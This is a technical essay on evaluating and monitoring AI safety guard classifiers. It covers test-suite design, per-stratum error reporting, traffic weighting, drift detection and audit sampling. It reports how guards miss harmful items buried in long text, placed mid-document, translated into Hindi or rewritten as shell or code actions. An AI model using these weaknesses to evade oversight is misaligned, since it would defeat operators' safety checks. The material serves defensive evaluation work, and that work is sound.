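An interaction is the difference between the effect of two changes together and the sum of their separate effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a version for three factors. For two it is

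I = Y(both changes) − [Y(baseline) + Δ₁ + Δ₂],

where Y is the result and each Δ is the effect of one change by itself.

In LongGuard's results for guards, putting the item in the middle of the prompt lowered recall by 7 points at 256 words but by 31 points at 16,384. A tester who varied position only in short texts, varied length only with the item at the ends, and then added the two effects would have overestimated recall in the middle of a long text by 24 points.

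### Testing pairs without testing everything

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate all the pair effects with fewer runs. Five factors with two levels each, coded as −1 and +1, give 32 combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of training choices for small language models, ran only the 16 whose codes multiply to +1. That is just enough to estimate 16 quantities: an average, five single effects and ten pair effects.

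The smaller set of runs can't distinguish the joint effect of factors 1 and 2 from the joint effect of the other three. If x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ = 1 in every run, then x₁x₂ always equals x₃x₄x₅. The method therefore works only if three factors acting together add little beyond what their pairs explain.

That assumption is doubtful for guards. An unsafe passage in the middle of a long source code file may be harder to find than any two of those conditions would suggest. Recall also can't fall below zero, so if two changes each reduce it from 60% to 20%, both together can't reduce it by 80 points. An interaction then appears even if the two causes are unrelated.

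*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used a larger version of the method to estimate all 28 pair effects among eight design choices from 167 configurations. Some combinations had one run and others had seven, so some estimates are much less precise than others.

Most operators will find it more practical to change one factor at a time, then vary a few pairs of factors together where there is a specific reason to. The best candidate is length with position, given the 24-point interaction. Length with language is another, because the same text can fill more windows in Hindi than in English. Operators should test position separately for prompts and responses, because it affects them differently.

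The tester should write down these comparisons before running anything. With 16 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 56% chance that at least one will look significant even if nothing has changed.

### A small suite with 32,200 inputs

Suppose an assistant answers questions in English and Hindi about documents that users upload, and can run simple tools. Its guard checks prompts and actions. The test suite in the table is a proposal that combines the published methods with the three-version control for dilution.

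| Stratum | Input | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English request alone | | Baseline for prompts |
| 2 | Same request with a trailing space | 1 | Background instability |
| 3 | Same request after five retrieved passages | 1 | Retrieved text |
| 4 | Same request as the last of eight user messages | 1 | Conversation history |
| 5 | Request at the end of 2,048 words of encyclopedia text | 1 | Added text |
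| 6 | Request in the middle of 2,048 words | 5 | Position in a shorter text |
| 7 | Request at the end of 16,384 words | 5 | Greater length, with the request last |
| 8 | Request in the middle of 16,384 words | 7 | Position in a long text |
| 9 | Eight copies in the middle of 16,384 words | 6 and 8 | Length (against 6) and dilution (against 8) |
| 10 | Request in the middle of 16,384 words of source code | 8 | Filler |
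| 11 | Hindi translation alone | 1 | Language |
| 12 | Hindi translation in the middle of 16,384 words of Hindi text | 8 and 11 | Language in long texts (against 8) and length in Hindi (against 11) |
| 13 | Agent's action as JSON | | Baseline for actions |
| 14 | Same JSON, with a Python tool added to the tool list | 13 | Background instability |
| 15 | Same action in Python | 14 | Notation |
| 16 | Same action as a shell command | 14 | Notation |
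| 17 | Natural long documents | | Error rates on real documents |

Testers can calculate two interactions from these strata. If the loss from stratum 7 to stratum 8 is larger than the loss from stratum 5 to stratum 6, the middle position lowers performance more in long texts. If the loss from stratum 11 to stratum 12 is larger than the loss from stratum 1 to stratum 8, long texts lower performance more in Hindi. The earlier messages in stratum 4 have to be harmless and unrelated to the request, or they could change its label.

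Strata 1 to 16 each contain 1,500 safe and 400 unsafe items, which makes 30,400 inputs. Stratum 17 has 1,500 safe documents but only 300 unsafe ones, because long unsafe documents are hard to find. The total is 32,200 inputs, of which 25,500 are safe and 6,700 are unsafe.

The labelling work is much smaller than that. People have to label 1,900 requests, 1,900 actions and 1,800 documents, or 5,600 items in all. Native speakers also have to check the Hindi translations, and reviewers have to confirm that the unsafe requests remain unsafe in their new context. If the guard also checked responses, the test would have three more strata (the response alone, at the start of a long answer, and in the middle of one), which would add 5,700 inputs.

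Short inputs cost little to run. To test all versions of the 1,938 agent steps in their main test, Demirkiran and Ernstberger spent about $200 on hosted models and $32 on computing time for the three guards they ran themselves. In the small suite, most of the expense comes from the five strata of 16,384-word inputs, which total 156 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens. An operator could begin with 300 safe items in each of these strata and keep all the unsafe ones. This would cut the text in these strata by 63%, and the test could still detect a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 5%, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 1% from 2%.

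## Reporting results and checking them on live traffic

A stress test with 17 strata gives 17 pairs of error rates, and publishing only their average can hide large differences between strata. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average false positive rate of 23.9% for the smaller version of Astroware AI's guard on the 17 languages of the PolyGuard test set. The table shows the error rates behind that average, in percent.

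| Language group | Number of languages | False positive rate | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 22.1 | 0.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 3 | 22.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 1 | 22.9 | 2.0 |
| Other European | 10 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 1 | 68.5 | 5.8 |
| Thai | 1 | 62.7 | 8.7 |
| Average | 17 | 23.9 | 1.9 |

The guard flags about two thirds of safe prompts in Hindi and Thai. The average false positive rate stays low because it weights each language equally and ten of the other languages are European. An operator whose safe prompts are half English and half Hindi can expect a false positive rate of about 45%.

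A breakdown can also mislead if the baseline comes from a different test. The text of *HaloGuard 1.0* compares each group with an English false positive rate of 4.3%, which comes from seven other benchmarks. This makes Chinese, Japanese and Korean look about five times worse than English. The 22.1% in the table appears to be the rate on the English part of the PolyGuard set, and the three languages are no worse than that. Most of the excess false positives are in Hindi and Thai.

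A report should name the worst stratum for each kind of error, but the worst result among many is partly due to chance. If true recall were 80% in each of 16 strata, and each stratum had 400 unsafe items, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 76.5%. The worst stratum needs its own confidence interval, and it should be tested again on new items if an important decision depends on the result.

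### One threshold and paired comparisons

Testers should score every stratum at the threshold that the operator will use. A tester who picks the best threshold for each stratum after seeing the results describes a classifier that nobody could deploy. Thresholds that depend on length are acceptable if the operator sets them before the test, using other data, and publishes the rule.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a guard is usable. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a reasoning guard with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the false positive rate was capped at 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Because so many scores are tied at the top, raising the threshold enough to remove some false alarms also removes most of the correct flags.

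How stable a guard looks also depends on the blocking threshold. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) had guards rate agents' actions 0, 0.5 or 1 and measured the flip rate, which is how often verdicts changed after rewording or translation. Small guards looked less stable when the threshold was 1 than when it was 0.5. The frontier models' adjusted flip rates were zero at both thresholds.

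The tables of Demirkiran and Ernstberger are a good model for reporting paired results. They give the flip rate above the placebo, the change in recall and the change in false positive rate, each with an interval. All three are useful because verdicts can change without a clear change in error rates. On AgentDojo, Llama 4 Maverick changed 2.6% more verdicts under the shell form than under the placebo, but chance could explain the changes in both of its error rates. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also count new errors directly, reporting, for example, that Claude Sonnet 5 missed one more of the 352 unsafe AgentDojo steps when the agent wrote them as code.

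Their intervals account for the similarity between steps from the same agent run. They drew whole runs at random, with replacement, recalculated the change in error rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. TS-Guard's false positives rose by 21.2 points under the shell form, with an interval of 17.7 to 24.2. A test on documents can use the same method if it draws each item together with all its versions.

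### Weighting the strata by real traffic

An operator can combine the strata into one number if the weights come from the deployment. Let q_s be the share of all unsafe traffic that falls in stratum s, and r_s the guard's recall there. Then

deployed recall = Σ q_s r_s, with the sum over all strata.

The same formula gives the deployed false positive rate if q_s is the share of safe traffic and r_s is the false positive rate. The table applies it to Llama Guard 3, using the results Chen and colleagues measured on short items inserted in encyclopedia text. The two traffic mixes are invented.

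| Input length | Unsafe recall | False positive rate | Mostly short mix | Longer mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 66.14% | 7.88% | 90% | 30% |
| 1,024 words | 37.73% | 4.19% | 10% | 30% |
| 4,096 words | 25.86% | 2.69% | 0% | 25% |
| 16,384 words | 15.68% | 1.94% | 0% | 15% |

For the mostly short mix, deployed recall is 0.9 × 66.14% + 0.1 × 37.73%, or 63%. For the longer mix, it is 0.3 × 66.14% + 0.3 × 37.73% + 0.25 × 25.86% + 0.15 × 15.68%, or 40%. If safe traffic has the same mix of lengths, the false positive rate also falls, from 7.5% to 4.6%.

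Overall recall must weight each input length by its share of unsafe traffic, which can differ from its share of all traffic. Suppose 90% of inputs have 256 words and 10% have 16,384, and that 0.1% of the short inputs and 0.5% of the long ones are unsafe. The long inputs then make up 36% of unsafe traffic. Weighting by all traffic would give a recall of 61% instead of the correct 48%. Long inputs can be counted from logs, but labels are needed to find out how many of them are unsafe.

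If the unsafe shares are unknown, the operator can still calculate recall for several plausible mixes. The result always lies between the lowest and highest stratum recalls, here 16% and 66%, whatever the weights. This is another reason to publish the recall of the worst stratum.

The calculation assumes that the operator runs the guard with the tested settings, that every real input belongs to a tested stratum, and that real unsafe inputs in each stratum are as easy to detect as the test items. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the test items were planted in encyclopedia text.

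Reweighting also can't correct for a change in policy. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied classifiers that may decline to answer. When only the mix of classes changed, exact reweighting raised precision from 0.753 to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of inputs. When the correct labels changed but the inputs didn't, comparing old and new inputs couldn't help correct the estimate.

Reusing items across strata makes a comparison between two strata more precise but a weighted average less precise. With 400 separate unsafe items in each stratum, the 40% estimate would have a margin of about 2.3 points. If the same 400 items appear in all four strata, an unusually easy set raises recall in every stratum at once, and the margin could be as large as 4.4 points. Drawing items at random, each with all its versions, gives the right margin in both cases.

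### A one-page reporting template

The proposed template combines the practices above with the settings that changed results in earlier tests. It fits on one page if the figures for each stratum go in an attached table.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Guard | Name, size and version, plus the version of any other model whose internal activity it reads |
| Input | Template, policy text, the part of the text to judge, and the history or documents included |
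| Output | Reasoning setting, output limit, and how to count middle and invalid verdicts |
| Long inputs | Tokenizer, window, stride, and rule for combining windows |
| Threshold | Value, target error rate, and the data behind the choice |
| Test items | Sources, number of distinct items, labelling method, agreement between labellers, and exclusions with reasons |
| Results for each stratum | Number of safe and unsafe items, unsafe recall, and false positive rate, with 95% intervals |
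| Invalid verdicts for each stratum | Separate counts for safe and unsafe items |
| Paired changes | Flip rate, placebo flip rate, new and corrected misses, new and corrected false alarms |
| Worst strata | Lowest recall and highest false positive rate, with intervals |
| Deployment estimate | Mix of safe and unsafe traffic, source of each mix, weighted error rates, and precision at the expected prevalence |
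| Gaps | Lengths, languages and formats that the deployment receives but the test left out |

### What two current reports disclose

OpenAI published *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) when it released the two policy-reading models. The table compares the classification results in that report with those in *HaloGuard 1.0*, which Astroware AI published in July 2026.

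| Field | *HaloGuard 1.0* | gpt-oss-safeguard report |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Average F1 of 90.9 for the smaller guard on seven benchmarks | 46.3% accuracy for the larger model on several policies at once, and F1 on two benchmarks |
| Recall and false positive rate | Averages and results by language group | Neither |
| Threshold | A separate one for each label, chosen on held-out data | Not stated |
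| Long inputs | Describes a sliding window but gives no error rates for it | No results |
| Languages | Prompt classification in 17 languages | Exam questions in 14 languages, with no classification |
| Flip rates and placebo | None | None |
| Intervals | None | None, although it calls one difference not statistically significant |

*HaloGuard 1.0* discloses more, including unfavorable results. But it gives the larger version's false positive rate as 3.5% in one table and 4.7% in another, and the share of unsafe prompts missed as 9.6% in the first and 7.7% in the second. The tables might use different thresholds or different sets of items, and readers could tell if each table stated its threshold and which items it covers.

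Astroware AI's corrected scores also need caution. The company reviewed 1,420 cases where the guard's verdict disagreed with the benchmark label, and judged 51.5% of the labels wrong. Correcting them lowered the smaller guard's measured rate of missed unsafe prompts from 9.5% to 3.1%. The company calls its corrected figures conservative because it did not review every failure, but it reviewed only disagreements, so cases where the guard and the label were both wrong still count as correct. A fairer correction would also check a random sample of agreements, with reviewers who can't see the guard's verdict.

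OpenAI's accuracy figure is low partly because an answer counts as correct only if the model matches the correct label for every policy it receives. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score 48%. The report doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy on any one of them. The measure is useful for ranking models on the same test, but an operator can't tell from it whether a model flags too much or too little.

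The multilingual scores are also easy to misread, because OpenAI tested whether the models could answer translated exam questions, which it states doesn't directly assess classification. A model could know a lot of chemistry in Swahili and still apply a moderation policy badly in that language.

### Watching scores without labels

After launch, labels arrive slowly or not at all, but the classifier still scores every input. Leong built a monitor that uses only these scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from ordinary traffic. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic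 exceeds a limit set using streams in which nothing changed.

Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each test used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. In 86.8% of tests, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without the change caused no alarm. An alarm came in all 800 tests, so the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms rather than missed changes. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

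These results measure how well a constructed change was detected, not how well a loss of accuracy would be. Most of the changed prompts were harmful, so a guard that gave them the same low scores as harmless prompts would have missed them all without triggering an alarm.

In one of the five changes, Leong placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters. This removed the entire harmful passage from 200 of the 300 texts. The monitor still raised alarms on those texts, so it was responding to the harmless text that remained.

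Ordinary variety in traffic can also cause false alarms. For one classifier, Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture of general requests, code, creative writing and conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% when Leong reset the alarm limit using the mixture. Even this mixture was cleaner than real traffic, because Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing.

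Small changes are harder to detect. The monitor detected at least 80% of cases only when about 20% or more of the incoming prompts had changed. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts in simulations. Its false alarm rate on mixed traffic was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results. Neither method would detect a rise in unsafe inputs from one in a thousand to two in a thousand.

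Leong also tried to repair the classifier's output after an alarm, without new labels. The repair uses prediction sets, which contain "safe", "unsafe" or both. Coverage is the share of sets that include the correct label, and the target is 90%. After an alarm, the method gives more weight to older labelled examples that resemble the new traffic.

For three of the four classifiers, the weighting had no effect and produced no visible error. A simple model could separate the old examples from the new ones perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell by 71.5 points, and the weighting recovered 1.5 of them. Compressing the classifier's internal representation to 32 numbers worked much better on a set of public jailbreak prompts, raising Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not test the compressed version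 on the other changes.

### Checks after a model update

A guard's scores can also change while its inputs stay the same. Probes are especially prone to this because their input is the internal activity of another model, which the operator may replace. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) made 18 comparisons in which they set a probe to flag 1% of safe prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or the threshold.

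In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison, and existing AUROC-based rules for spotting outdated probes identified none of the 18. A report therefore needs to state the model version as well as the threshold.

The operator can check the threshold by keeping the safe prompts used to set it and scoring them again after each update. If the guard flagged 10 of 1,000 before an update and flags 150 after it, the threshold needs resetting. Shire and Kim found that resetting it on stored or new safe prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine comparisons. Checking recall also requires a stored set of unsafe prompts.

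They also compared ways to detect the problem. A check that estimated the new false positive rate from the average and spread of the stored prompts' scores caught 91.8% of the updates that at least doubled or halved the rate, and it cleared 89.8% of the others. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores caught more of the damaging updates but cleared only 54.3% of the others. Estimating the error rate directly therefore gave far fewer needless alarms than testing for any change in the scores. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes a similar argument about moderation and adds that a small rise in targeted abuse can matter even when traffic as a whole barely changes.

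### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

The share of inputs that a guard blocks is a poor warning sign for missed harm, because a new kind of harmful request that passes the guard looks like safe traffic. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) therefore monitor the estimated probability that each verdict is wrong. They train two small probes on the guard's internal activity, one for its "safe" verdicts and one for its "unsafe" verdicts. They raise an alarm when likely errors become more common than in a reference period.

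Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding one of ten harm categories that the probes had not seen in training. Every category set off an alarm in all ten runs. At the first alarm, the new category typically made up 11.5% of traffic, far above the usual share of harmful requests. The probes also need labelled examples of the operator's policy at the start and access to the guard's internals. They acknowledge that the monitor can miss a loss of accuracy if the rate of low-confidence verdicts stays the same. Longer documents could have that effect if they made the guard confidently wrong, but the tests used only single-turn English data.

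### Reading a random sample

People still have to read some of the traffic to find errors that every automatic system misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. They drew 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and psychologists read the ones that the model flagged but Ash's safety classifier did not.

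The psychologists confirmed 80 cases. In 77 of them, Ash's main model had offered crisis resources anyway. In the other three, which involved self-harm, the user received none in that conversation.

This search could find only cases that the judging model flagged. Clinicians therefore also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing any system's verdict. Six involved suicide risk or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the failure rate, based on zero failures in 600 conversations.

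The 3/n rule comes from asking how high the failure rate p could be if n random conversations contain no failure. The chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If clinicians read n conversations and find no failures, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the true failure rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, a sample of n conversations would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the clinicians would have to read 30,000 conversations and find no failures.

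The rule works only because the sample was random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the labels alone can show from what random sampling adds. Without random sampling, finding no failures in 600 conversations doesn't limit how many there could be in the other 19,400.

The 0.5% limit is also easy to misunderstand because it covers all conversations, and most of them carry no risk. In the sample, 1% of conversations involved suicide risk or self-harm, so a failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations would mean that Ash failed in half of those. Having so few risk cases also makes the judging model's results uncertain. It flagged all six cases, but the 95% interval for its sensitivity (recall) runs from 54.1% to 100%.

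A sample of this size will usually miss very rare failures. A random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations would miss all three known failures about 91% of the time. The audit also covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may write differently from other users.

An audit of a guard faces the same problem. The guard in the earlier example catches 900 of the 1,000 unsafe inputs among a million and passes about 989,000 inputs in total. If reviewers read 600 of the passed inputs and find nothing unsafe, up to 0.5% of the passed inputs, or about 4,950, could still be unsafe. The reviewers can therefore conclude only that recall is at least 15%. They would have to read about 3,300 passed inputs without finding an unsafe one to show that recall is at least 50%.

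Sampling flagged and passed inputs separately makes better use of reviewers' time. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark because true violations were rare. The researchers still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their intervals for sensitivity were wide.

An operator can divide the inputs that the classifier passed by length, language and score, then read more from the groups where misses seem likely. The operator has to choose inputs at random within each group and weight each group's error rate by its share of all passed inputs. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) develops this approach for small labelling budgets. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful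 Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few labelled inputs with many unlabelled ones, at a ratio of 1 to 15 in its experiments.

The sample for review should include inputs with very low scores. Long safe text can push the score of a harmful input well below the threshold, so reviewers who read only borderline cases would miss that input. Long documents with very low scores therefore need a random sample of their own.
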